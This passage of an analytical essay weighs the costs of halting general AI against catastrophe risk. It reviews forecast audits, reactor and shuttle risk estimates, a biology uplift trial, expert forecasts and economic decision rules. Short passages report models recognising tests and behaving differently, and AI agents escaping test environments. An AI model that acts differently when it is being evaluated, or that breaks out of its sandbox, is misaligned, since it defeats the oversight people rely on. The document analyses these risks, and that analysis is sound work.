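How much society would lose from a halt to general AI systems depends partly on whether specialised ones can do the work people hope general ones will do. Little is lost if a program built for biology can design a medicine that a general system would have found, but if only a much more general system could have found it, patients who needed it will die during the halt. Most of the other benefits would be delayed, not lost.

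Under the invented figures used earlier for a year of testing, waiting costs €50 billion a year, so a 30-year halt would cost €1.5 trillion, without discounting. If the possible damage is €10 trillion, the halt is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of disaster by at least 15 percentage points, compared with 0.5 for a one-year wait. Yudkowsky and Soares would reject the €10 trillion figure, since they are talking about the death of everyone alive and the loss of all later generations. If that loss is valued highly enough, even a tiny probability of it would justify the halt, but the same calculation would justify halting almost anything that someone could plausibly connect with extinction.

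## Whether the chance of a catastrophe can be estimated well enough to act on

Anyone who weighs the losses from a halt against the disaster it might prevent needs an estimate of how likely that disaster is. SaferAI's researchers think they can produce one, while Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasters have no relevant past events to count. People who want developers to prove safety, or who want nobody to build a superintelligence, try to decide without a full estimate.

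A rough estimate can still help. Suppose a worker's true risk of death is 1 in 10,000 a year. An estimate within a factor of ten would fall between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. Britain's middle risk band for workers runs from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million, so an inspector would reach the same conclusion from any of these estimates.

### Environmental forecasts, checked afterwards

Environmental impact statements contain thousands of predictions, and a few researchers have checked how some of them turned out. In the 1980s, Paul Culhane and colleagues examined 239 forecasts from 29 US statements. Few were clearly wrong, but most were too vague to confirm. Almost any result would fit a prediction of "some increase in noise" from a new road, for example.

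A British audit had better results. In *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects*, Wood, Dipper and Jones (2000) used site visits, interviews and documents to check predictions about 28 projects that had received planning permission. They could check only 488 of the 865 predictions, and 383 of those (79%) were accurate or nearly accurate. The success rate for all 865 could be anywhere from 44%, if the other 377 were all wrong, to 88%, if they were all right.

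Buckley (1991), in *Auditing the precision and accuracy of environmental impact predictions in Australia*, reviewed 181 statements and found the predictions less than 50% accurate, according to Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Who's Assessing the Assessments*. This figure isn't directly comparable with the much higher British one, because Wood and colleagues counted the predictions that came true or nearly true, while Buckley scored how close the predicted size of an impact came to the measured size. On Buckley's scale, 50% means an error of a factor of two.

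Studies that check past forecasts often report missing data. Bailey and Hobbs, in *Environmental auditing*, found that forecasts for artificial waterways in Western Australia were encouragingly accurate, but they could not check many of them because nobody had monitored the effects. *Dealing with uncertainty in impact assessment*, from EIANZ, the professional body for environmental practitioners in Australia and New Zealand, describes the results of the few such studies as mixed. Assessors rarely miss an impact altogether, but they often misjudge its size.

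One mine in South Australia did keep records. According to *A retrospective view of the quality of the fauna component*, the mine's impact statement had confirmed or predicted more than 95% of the amphibian, reptile and bird species recorded there over the next ten years, but it did less well with mammals. The mine's own operator made the comparison, and listing the animals that live in a place is easier than predicting how a mine will affect them.

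All these forecasts are about familiar effects, such as those on noise, dust and wildlife. They suggest that assessors can usually predict such effects of ordinary projects to well within a factor of ten, although the forecasts that nobody checked may have been less accurate.

Officials also have to predict what their rules will cost. A study published in 2000 by Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson compared predicted with actual costs for 28 rules, most of them American. Officials had overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated it for only three. But for rules from the US environmental and workplace safety agencies, estimates of the cost per unit of pollution or risk removed were too low about as often as they were too high. The totals were too high partly because the rules achieved less than officials expected, for instance because some firms didn't comply,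 so officials had probably overestimated the benefits too.

### Reactors and space shuttles

Rare accidents are a harder test of risk estimates. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. The world's commercial reactors have now run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years in total, so that rate implies about one core melt. There have been three accidents with core melts: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, where three reactors melted. If the study's rate were right, three or more accidents would happen by chance about 8% of the time. The estimate was probably too low, perhaps by a factor of three, but the record doesn't prove it.

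People disagree about what to count. Counting melted reactors instead of accidents gives a rate of 1 in 4,000. The study examined American designs, so its defenders can leave out Chernobyl, whose Soviet design was very different, and get close to 1 in 10,000. Critics add partial meltdowns in early reactors, such as Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966. Operators reply that they learned from every accident and that the old record overstates today's danger. The counts that include only large commercial plants all fall within a factor of ten of the 1975 figure.

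However, a review panel led by the physicist Harold Lewis concluded in 1978 that the analysts had greatly understated the margin of error in that figure. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its support for the study's summary in January 1979, two months before the accident at Three Mile Island.

Builders of some newer reactors claim that each reactor has a less than 1 in a million chance of a core melt per year. Nobody can check this against operating records, because about 400 reactors would have to run for 7,500 years without a core melt before statisticians could be 95% confident that the claim is true.

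Before the Challenger accident of 1986, NASA's managers put the chance of losing a space shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while some working engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. Over the whole program, NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. The engineers didn't have a large sample of flights either, but they knew how the parts had behaved, including the rubber seals that hot gas had damaged on earlier flights.

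### When the analysis itself may be wrong

A reactor's parts have a record even if its worst accident doesn't. For some dangers, analysts have only a theoretical argument, and their estimate holds only if the argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how much difference this can make. They write X for the catastrophe and A for "the argument is sound":

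P(X) = P(X if A) × P(A) + P(X if not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at 1 in a billion. The report looks solid, so a reader gives it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw. If it does contain one, the reader would put the risk of a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000.

| | Chance | Risk in that case | Adds to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The analysis is sound | 999 in 1,000 | 1 in a billion | About 1 in a billion |
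| The analysis is flawed | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |

The total is just over 1 in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

The chance of a serious flaw may be higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model of biomedical publishing which suggests that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. In a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying.

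An estimate of risk can be wrong because of a mistake in the theory, in the model that applies the theory to a case, or in the calculation. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats rock. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 understood the theory, but their model left out a reaction that supplied most of the energy. They expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. In 1999 NASA lost a spacecraft at Mars because one program used imperial units and another used metric.

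Ord and colleagues developed their argument with particle colliders in mind. Before a collider in New York State began work in 2000, some people worried that it might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Physicists answered that cosmic rays cause similar collisions all over the universe and have not destroyed the stars. From this they calculated a risk below 2 in a billion for each year of operation. The calculation took around 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the stated risk.

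The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the safety case. The physicists had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but people can only ever observe a planet that has survived, however dangerous the universe is. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and calculated that the risk was below 1 in a trillion a year. Their limit was lower than the original one, so correcting the flaw revealed no danger, but the physicists had not known that when they switched the collider on.

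The review for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) was stronger because it used several arguments, each covering part of the risk that the one before it was wrong. Some people feared that the machine would create a black hole. The reviewers argued first that any such black hole would evaporate at once. If that was wrong, a black hole that lasted would probably keep its electric charge, and charged black holes made by cosmic rays would already have done visible damage. If that was wrong too, either the black hole would take longer to consume the Earth than the planet has left, or similar black holes would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

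The reviewers did not publish a probability. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one of them, Michelangelo Mangano, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference. If the reasoning has even a 1 in a billion chance of containing a serious error, a figure that small has almost no bearing on the total risk.

The formula is weak because one of its inputs, the chance of disaster if the analysis is flawed, is usually a guess. For the LHC, Ord and colleagues calculated how low that chance would need to be. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety review had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody could claim that without a further argument. A physicist could reply that a flaw in a paper about black holes doesn't raise the chance of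 the world ending to anything near 1 in 1,000, and the formula can't settle who is right.

Critics also worry that this reasoning would forbid every action, since nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil is safe. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible way for a falling pencil to destroy the world, so holding on to it is just as likely to cause a catastrophe. They also apply their formula to doubts about their own method. Someone who is 90% sure that Ord and colleagues are wrong, and that the report's estimate of 1 in a billion should stand, would still arrive at a risk of about 1 in 10 million.

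For AI, the formula matters most when a developer claims that a risk is extremely small. It hardly changes an estimate of 10%, because a small chance of error adds little to a number that large. It can also lower an estimate that is close to 100%. The argument that superintelligence would kill everyone has about six steps. A reader who is 90% sure of each step, assuming the earlier ones hold, would be only 53% sure that all six hold, although the conclusion could still be true for some other reason.

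### Where estimates of unprecedented dangers come from

In a chapter of Beard and Hobson's *An Anthology of Global Risk* (2024), SJ Beard, Thomas Rowe and James Fox reviewed how researchers estimate the chance of a catastrophe. They collected 67 claims about 13 kinds of hazard, from asteroids to AI, and informally rated the methods behind them.

| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Ease of use |
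|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophical arguments from humanity's place in history | Very low | Very low | High |
| Simple models based on past events | Low | Low | High |
| One person's judgement | Low to medium | Very low | High |
| Surveys of experts | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | Medium to high | High | Low |
| Adapting a detailed scientific model, such as a climate model | High | High | Very low |

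The easiest methods are generally the weakest. About 45% of the sources, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on somebody's opinion, without direct reference to data, a model or a formal argument.

A model can also go badly wrong. Two assessments used the same simple model to estimate the chance that laboratory research on influenza would start a pandemic. The model combines the chance that a worker catches the virus with the chance that it then escapes. Their estimates differed by a factor of more than ten million. A government that read only one of them could have concluded that the danger was serious or that it was negligible, depending on which one it read.

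Beard, Rowe and Fox want more structured expert judgement, such as the Delphi technique, in which experts answer separately, read an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then answer again. This may stop a prominent expert from swaying the rest, but it can't supply knowledge that none of them has.

### An experiment in a biology laboratory

Experiments can provide some inputs to an estimate of AI risk. One of the most common fears is that an AI model will help untrained people make a biological weapon. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested part of that idea in a Massachusetts laboratory.

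In a randomized trial, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt tasks that stand in for the steps of building a virus. Of these, 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone received safety training and a four-hour course on using AI, but no biology lessons. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each participant was in.

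| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence of tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| What forecasters had expected for the core sequence | 27% | 12% |

The AI group did slightly worse on the main measure, but the result is very uncertain because there were only nine successes in total. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI may have cut the success rate by about three-quarters, multiplied it by more than two and a half, or had any effect in between. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

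The forecasters were biology experts and people with a strong record of predicting events. Their forecast of the AI group's success rate was about five times too high. But they expected AI to multiply the success rate by 2.25, and the trial doesn't rule that out. They mainly underestimated how hard the work is for beginners, with or without AI.

The trial showed signs of a smaller benefit. Participants with AI succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

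The models had already outscored experts on written biology tests, yet participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Beginners may not know what to ask or how to spot a wrong answer, and a video shows them what to do with their hands. Heavy users of AI did no better than light users. So a high score on a written test is a poor substitute for an experiment of this kind.

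The trial provides little evidence about trained biologists or government laboratories. It also left out the work of buying materials and setting up a laboratory, which would make a real project harder. The models it tested date from mid-2025. Several generations have followed, and nobody appears to have published a similar trial of the newer ones.

The trial narrows only one of the inputs that a risk assessor needs. Without it, though, an assessor might have used the forecasters' 27%.

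### Expert forecasts

When analysts cannot test a risk by experiment, they ask people to estimate it. The Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, ran a tournament in 2022 with 80 experts on various dangers and 89 "superforecasters", people with a proven record of predicting world events. They spent months reading one another's arguments, but this did little to bring the two groups' estimates together. At the end, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at about 0.4%.

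Those medians are within a factor of ten of each other, but both could be wrong. Agreement within a group is also weak evidence that its estimate is right when its members have read the same few arguments.

The tournament also asked about events that have since happened. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so in July 2025. Both groups also underestimated progress on several other tests. The institute found no clear relationship between forecasters' accuracy on these questions and their beliefs about extinction, so it is not yet clear from the record whether the worried or the unworried forecasters deserve more trust.

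In a later study by the institute, specialists in biology and biosecurity estimated the risk of epidemics caused by people. The median estimate was about a 0.3% chance per year of one that kills more than 100,000 people, rising to 1.5% once AI models could match a top team of virologists on a difficult written test. Most participants expected models to reach that level no earlier than 2030, but a test in 2025 suggested that one already had.

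The specialists expected AI to do well on the written test later than it did. The biology trial suggests that forecasters may also overestimate how much that ability helps someone working in a laboratory. The first error makes the final estimate too low and the second makes it too high, but nobody knows by how much.

Some critics would therefore stop using numbers of this kind. Budish (2021), in *AI's Risky Business*, argues that the numbers give false certainty, and that governments should rely on qualitative judgement and public discussion for a technology that changes quickly and behaves differently in different places. Reflective Altruism's blog post *Epistemics (Part 10)* objects to a common argument about extreme risks, in which a writer makes a surprising claim, says that it surely deserves at least a 1% chance, and concludes that the stakes are so large that 1% is enough to demand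 action. The post objects that the writer has offered no new evidence and could have treated many other frightening claims the same way.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies with the case of Challenger. The engineers who warned against the launch had no large statistical trials either. Most decisions about risk depend on imprecise, contested probabilities that experts draw from qualitative evidence. This is a good answer to anyone who demands precise figures before acting, but the comparison is less helpful for estimating the size of the AI risk, because the shuttle engineers had damaged seals to examine. The nearest equivalent is the AI agents that broke out of their test environments in 2026, and those incidents are better evidence about the risk of escape than about the risk of extinction.

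### What tests of AI models can support

Developers can usually rely on more than opinion, since they can test the model itself. But METR said in 2026 that its tasks no longer measured the strongest models reliably. If a model completes nearly every task, testers learn only that its limit lies beyond the longest ones. This is a serious problem for a developer who wants to argue that a model is too weak to be dangerous, because the developer has to show an upper limit on the model's ability. The longer tasks that METR added in November allow it to measure stronger models, but later models may complete nearly all of those too.

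Models can also recognise tests. Joe Needham and colleagues gave leading 2025 models a mixture of records from tests and ordinary use. Given one record of each kind, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group. This shows only that the models could recognise tests, but researchers have also seen some models change their behaviour because they recognised one.

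The collider formula can also be applied to test results. Suppose testers establish that an agent causes serious harm in fewer than 1 in 100,000 tasks, but think there is a 5% chance that it recognised the test and behaved better than usual. If it did, the true rate might be 1 in 1,000. The overall rate is then about 1 in 17,000, six times the measured one. Running ten times as many tests would barely change this, because the chance that the agent recognised the test would still be 5%. It would help more to make the test harder to recognise or to watch the agent in real use.

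### Which risks can be estimated to within a factor of ten

| Risk | Within a factor of ten? | What would improve the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A medical program misreads X-rays | Yes, once hospitals check enough cases | Checks at each new hospital and after each update |
| Next year's losses from AI-assisted cybercrime | Probably, for common types of attack | Compulsory incident reports |
| A core melt in an existing type of reactor | Roughly | More years of operation, and reports of small failures |
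| An AI-assisted biological attack that kills thousands | No | Repeated laboratory trials with new models, and data on how often suppliers stop suspicious orders |
| AI permanently escapes human control | No | Tests that models can't recognise, and predictions of smaller incidents that come true |

For the risks in the first three rows, people can count either the harm itself or the small failures that lead to it. Those entries may become outdated, because a new model could change criminals' methods within months and make last year's losses a poor guide to future losses.

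Biological risk is the one whose estimate more research could probably improve, because it has separate steps and researchers can measure several of them. A trial with ten times as many participants would narrow the interval considerably, although it would be expensive and the models might be out of date before it finished. The number of people who would attempt an attack will remain hard to estimate.

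For loss of control, experts disagree about the steps as well as the probabilities. Ziosi and colleagues describe a lack of stable scientific consensus on frontier AI in general, and Jackson and colleagues note that most work on catastrophic AI risk is still qualitative, with few methods for assigning probabilities to its scenarios. An honest range might run from well under 1% to well over 10%. Such a range can still settle some decisions. With the invented figures used earlier, a year of testing is worthwhile if the chance of disaster is above 0.5%, so everyone who believes the chance is between 1% and 30% should agree to the year. People on either side of 0.5% will disagree, and the two medians from the 2022 tournament, 0.4% and 3%, happen to fall on either side. (Those figures cover all AI until 2100, so they overstate the risk from any one system.)

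Even when no catastrophe has occurred, Ord and colleagues suggest testing an analysis by checking whether it correctly predicts smaller and more common disasters. A group that claims to know the risk of losing control of AI could publish a forecast of how many agents will escape from test environments next year, how far they will get and how long people will take to notice. A few years of good forecasts wouldn't prove the group right about the worst case, but if its forecasts were wrong by a factor of a hundred, it would struggle to defend its estimate of anything rarer.

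## How to decide when a loss may be permanent or without limit

A government that trusted an estimate of the chance of catastrophe would still need a rule for deciding what to do. The usual rule is cost-benefit analysis, under which officials take a precaution if it costs less than the loss it prevents on average. Economists developed this method for losses that a society survives, and they disagree about whether it still works when everyone might die.

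### A standard calculation for an enormous loss

About 330 million people live in the United States. A programme that lowers the chance of all of them dying by 0.1 percentage points saves 330,000 lives on average. American agencies value a statistical life at roughly $10 million, which makes the programme worth $3.3 trillion, about a tenth of what the country produces in a year.

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley use more cautious figures. They consider a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people, including about five in nine Americans if everyone faces the same risk. They value a life at $7 million, the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range. Lowering the chance of such a catastrophe this decade by 1 in 1,000 is then worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting at 7% a year for ten years. They estimate that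 a ten-year package of precautions would cost less than $400 billion, so the benefits exceed the cost even when the calculation counts only American lives. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive, so the benefits still exceed the cost if the calculation leaves out people not yet born. With figures they consider more realistic, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

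They leave out distant generations partly for political reasons. If the loss of all future people counted as overwhelmingly bad, a government could justify extreme sacrifices today for a tiny reduction in risk, and voters would reject that.

The 1-in-1,000 reduction is the weakest number. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge set of worlds that fit the evidence about ours, and say it is plausible that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every 1,000. On the cautious figures, the package breaks even if it prevents a catastrophe in about one of every 1,600. Using Toby Ord's estimates, they put the combined risk from AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war at 1.85% a decade, so the package would have to remove only a thirtieth of that risk to break even. If the true risk were ten times smaller, the package would have to remove a third of it, which is a much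 bolder claim.

Most of the money would go to vaccines, protective equipment and monitoring for new diseases, with at most about $10 billion for AI. Preventing another Covid-19 would be enough to justify the pandemic measures. Shulman and Thornley therefore make a good case for spending more on precautions, but a government could accept it and still not know whether to permit a particular AI system.

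Putting a dollar value on a life also works only for small changes in risk. Many Americans could pay $10,000 to remove a 1-in-1,000 risk of death. At that rate, removing a 10% risk would be worth $1 million per person, which most people don't have, and the lives of the whole population would be worth more than a century of national output. The method can still give a sensible price for a small change in the chance of a disaster, however large the disaster.

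### Jones on growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones models the decision whether to use AI at all. He imagines an AI that raises people's consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. He says he made up these figures to show how the trade-off works.

An average American consumes about $40,000 a year, and the usual value of a statistical life implies that a year of life is worth about $250,000, or six times as much. Running the AI for one more year adds 10% to consumption and carries a 1% chance of losing everything, so it is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times a year's consumption. The ratio rises from six as people get richer, because an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more, and they should stop running the AI when the ratio reaches ten.

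How soon that happens depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks, which economists describe with a number called gamma (γ). If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption improves life by the same amount. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so wealth can improve life only up to a limit.

| γ | Years of using the AI | Consumption at the end | Total chance of extinction |
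|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, society should stop when a year of life is worth five years' consumption instead of ten. The average American already values a year of life at more than five years' consumption, so society should never start, for any of the three values of γ.

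In a second model the danger comes all at once, when society adopts the AI. Jones calculates the highest chance of extinction worth accepting.

| γ | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption at once | Growth of 10%, and half as many deaths each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just over 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, because the benefit of wealth has a ceiling. Longer lives can justify a larger risk because their benefit has no such ceiling. If AI doubled life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, a person could rationally accept about a 1-in-4 chance that everyone dies first. Caring more about the future can lower or raise the acceptable risk. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, a much lower discount rate cuts it from 7.1% to 3.1% if life expectancy stays the same, but raises it from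 30% to 91% if life expectancy doubles.

These results assume that the only options are to use the AI now or never use it. Jones acknowledges that safety research might lower the risk, in which case it may be best to wait. Tom Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* adds the option of a pause, and a correction to it in August 2025 found settings in which some pause is best. If the same cures could arrive 20 years later at a tenth of the risk, the 1-in-4 figure would not tell us how much risk people should accept today.

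Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10% of people, because each person's risk is the same in both cases. Many people think extinction is worse. He also uses an average American as his typical person. Under his formula, with γ at 2 and a yearly risk of 2%, that person should refuse the AI, but someone who consumes half as much should accept it. Extinction would kill both, so a government or company that makes the choice imposes one group's preference on the other.

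### How much to spend if AI is coming anyway

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that somebody will build advanced AI and asks how much to spend on making it safer. In his starting case, there is a 1% chance of extinction about ten years from now. Spending a full year's national income would remove a quarter of that risk, and no amount could remove more than half. He finds that Americans should spend 15.8% of national income every year until the danger passes, counting only the benefit to people alive today.

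He compares this with Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of a year's output to limit a disease that killed roughly 0.3% of those at risk. He doesn't claim 4% was the right amount.

Nobody knows the true values of the inputs, so Jones ran the model 10 million times with values drawn from wide ranges. The best amount to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1% of national income. In 65% of the runs it was at least 1%, and Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, puts 1% at more than $310 billion a year. In 33% of the runs it was zero, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

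Ten million runs do not amount to ten million pieces of evidence. Jones chose the ranges, and the averages follow from them. With his other starting figures unchanged, the best amount falls to zero once the risk drops below roughly 0.3% for the decade. The median AI expert in the 2022 forecasting tournament gave a 3% chance of extinction by 2100. Spread evenly, that is nearly 0.4% a decade, just enough to justify spending. The superforecasters' 0.4% works out at about 0.05% a decade, which is not. (Many people who worry about AI expect most of the danger soon, so spreading it evenly may be wrong.)

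### Weitzman's dismal theorem

All these calculations put a finite value on the worst case. The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman studied what happens when losses have no clear limit, using climate change as his example. Whether an average settles on a number depends on how fast losses grow compared with how fast their probabilities fall. Here are two invented dangers:

| Yearly chance | Loss from danger A | Adds to the average | Loss from danger B | Adds to the average |
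|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | €1 billion | €10 million | €1 billion | €10 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | €5 billion | €5 million | €20 billion | €20 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | €25 billion | €2.5 million | €400 billion | €40 million |

If the pattern continues, the average loss from danger A settles at €20 million a year. For danger B, each rarer event adds more to the average than the one before, so the average grows without limit and an official has no figure to compare with the cost of a precaution.

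Weitzman (2008), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argues that serious uncertainty can turn an ordinary danger into one like B. In outline:

1. Future living standards depend on something like the climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide. Scientists can estimate how widely the possible outcomes are spread, but only from a limited number of studies.
2. The true spread may therefore be wider than it looks. Allowing for this turns a bell curve into one with "fat tails", in which the probability of extreme outcomes falls much more slowly.
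3. Weitzman assumes, as many economists do, that losing a dollar hurts more the poorer people are, and that this hurt has no limit as consumption approaches zero.
4. Far enough into the tail, the hurt grows faster than the probability shrinks. The value today of one extra guaranteed unit of future consumption is then infinite.

More research makes the tail of the probability distribution thinner, but no finite number of studies removes the problem. Weitzman concludes that a vaguer probability for an extreme loss is a reason to give that loss more weight, whereas officials often ignore a remote danger because its probability is vague.

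He puts a very large but limited value on avoiding the end of civilisation, much like the value of a statistical life. This gives a finite answer, and he doesn't recommend spending everything on prevention. The result then depends mostly on that value and may depend less on the discount rate, which climate economists had argued about for years.

### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who pioneered cost-benefit models of climate change, accepts the mathematics but thinks it rarely applies. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he points out that it requires either very fat tails or very strong aversion to loss, and that the harm must also be unlimited as consumption nears zero. He finds this last assumption unrealistic, because a society that accepted it would pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were 1 in a number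 written as 10 followed by a million zeros.

He suggests a practical test. Suppose a city bans building within 100 metres of a fault line, based on earthquakes that happen once a century. Planners can repeat the analysis for a once-in-1,000-years earthquake, then a once-in-10,000-years one. If the safe distance stays near 100 metres, extreme events hardly affect the decision. If it rises to 200, then 400, then 1,000 metres and never settles, the city has Weitzman's problem.

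Nordhaus also notes that the theorem doesn't include policies. If nothing anyone can do would prevent the very worst outcomes, they shouldn't affect what the government does, even if they make the expected loss infinite. He looked at evidence on past climates and historical collapses in consumption, and did not find tails fat enough to make the expected loss infinite. A later paper, *Testing the dismal theorem*, examined estimates of climate damage from three widely used models. The estimates from two models didn't support the theorem, while those from the third did when the discount rate was low.

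The infinite loss in Weitzman's theorem need not apply to extinction caused by AI. Weitzman's catastrophe is consumption that shrinks towards zero, which his formula treats as infinitely bad. Jones uses a similar formula for the value of consumption, but his catastrophe is death, which he gives a value of zero, so people can lose only what their lives are worth. The loss from extinction is then finite unless someone gives unlimited value to the generations that would never be born. Weitzman's warning about vague probabilities still applies, because an assessor who leaves out the extreme cases for lack of data may leave out most of the expected loss.

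### The ruin argument

Nassim Taleb and four co-authors object to averages for a different reason. Their 2014 paper *The Precautionary Principle* concerns "ruin", a loss from which nobody recovers. Suppose a gambler repeatedly stakes everything on a bet that triples the money nine times in ten and otherwise loses it all. Each bet has an excellent average return, but the chance of having any money left after 50 rounds is about 0.5%.

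Taleb and his co-authors say a society that keeps accepting small chances of ruin will eventually be ruined. They would therefore not weigh ruin against benefits, and would put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. They limit this rule to harm that could spread across the world. They think ordinary risk management is enough for nuclear power on a modest scale, because even a terrible accident would stay fairly local. But they would apply the stricter rule to genetically modified crops. Many plant scientists disagree, because they see no realistic way for the crops to cause a global disaster.

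The argument is strongest against approving risks one at a time. If each new generation of AI models had a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing extinction, a regulator might approve every one. After 100 generations, the cumulative chance of extinction would be almost 10%.

Small repeated risks add up to near-certain ruin only if they stay about the same size. If the risk started at 1 in 1,000 and halved with each generation, the total would never exceed about 1 in 500. Refusing a technology can also leave people exposed to another kind of ruin, such as a natural pandemic that better medicine would have stopped. Someone still has to judge which chances of ruin are realistic.

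### Sunstein and the worst case

Cass Sunstein, who proposed a narrower rule for catastrophes because he objected to strong precaution, makes more use of numbers. He gives three reasons for taking extra care. People sometimes underestimate the expected loss from an unlikely catastrophe. Politicians put off precautions that have immediate costs but much later benefits. And sometimes nobody can assign a probability. He still wants officials to choose cost-effective precautions and to consider the dangers those precautions create.

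When officials don't know the probabilities, they can use maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If the worst result of building a superintelligence is extinction and the worst result of a halt is slower medical progress, officials using maximin would choose the halt, whether the chance of extinction were 1 in 2 or 1 in a trillion. Applied to everyday life, the rule would also forbid acts with a tiny risk of death, such as crossing a road to buy food.

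In his article *Maximin* (2020), Sunstein calls it a terrible rule for regulation in general but attractive in four situations:

- The worst case is very bad and fairly likely.
- It is very unlikely, but so bad that its expected cost is still large.
- The probabilities have fat tails.
- Nobody can assign probabilities.

In the first two cases, ordinary cost-benefit analysis may recommend the same thing as maximin, so maximin adds little. In the other two, maximin can change the decision, but Sunstein warns against using it if removing the danger would cost a great deal or mean giving up very large benefits. He also describes "miracles", the opposite of worst cases, which are huge benefits whose probability is small or unknown.

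Advanced AI fits the last situation fairly well, since experts can't agree on the probability of losing control. It is much less clear that society would lose little by refusing it. People who expect AI to cure most cancers will think Sunstein's warning applies, but those who expect existing and specialised AI to provide most of the benefits will not. And if a halt could also end in catastrophe, people using maximin have to decide which catastrophe is worse.

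### What waiting is worth

People considering whether to build a technology can also put off the decision. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that an irreversible decision gives up the chance to act on later information, a loss that is easy to overlook. If a government floods a valley for a dam, it can't use anything it later learns about the valley's value, but if it waits, it can still build the dam. The value of keeping the choice open is called option value. Henry also showed that officials who consider only the average outcome, ignoring the uncertainty around it, will approve irreversible projects too readily.

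Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 100 if it is sound and a loss of 500 if it has a hidden flaw, and the chance of a flaw is 0.1. Using it now is worth

0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40.

Waiting a year cuts the benefit to 90, but a test during that year has a chance q of revealing the flaw if there is one. If the test reveals it, the government refuses the technology and loses nothing. Waiting is therefore worth

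0.9 × 90 − 0.1 × (1 − q) × 500 = 31 + 50q.

This is more than 40 if q exceeds 0.18, so even a test that misses four flaws in five justifies the delay. The calculation requires only that people can't undo the loss and have some chance of learning about it in time, so it holds even for people who aren't risk-averse.

A larger loss doesn't simply strengthen the case for a test, as the same example shows:

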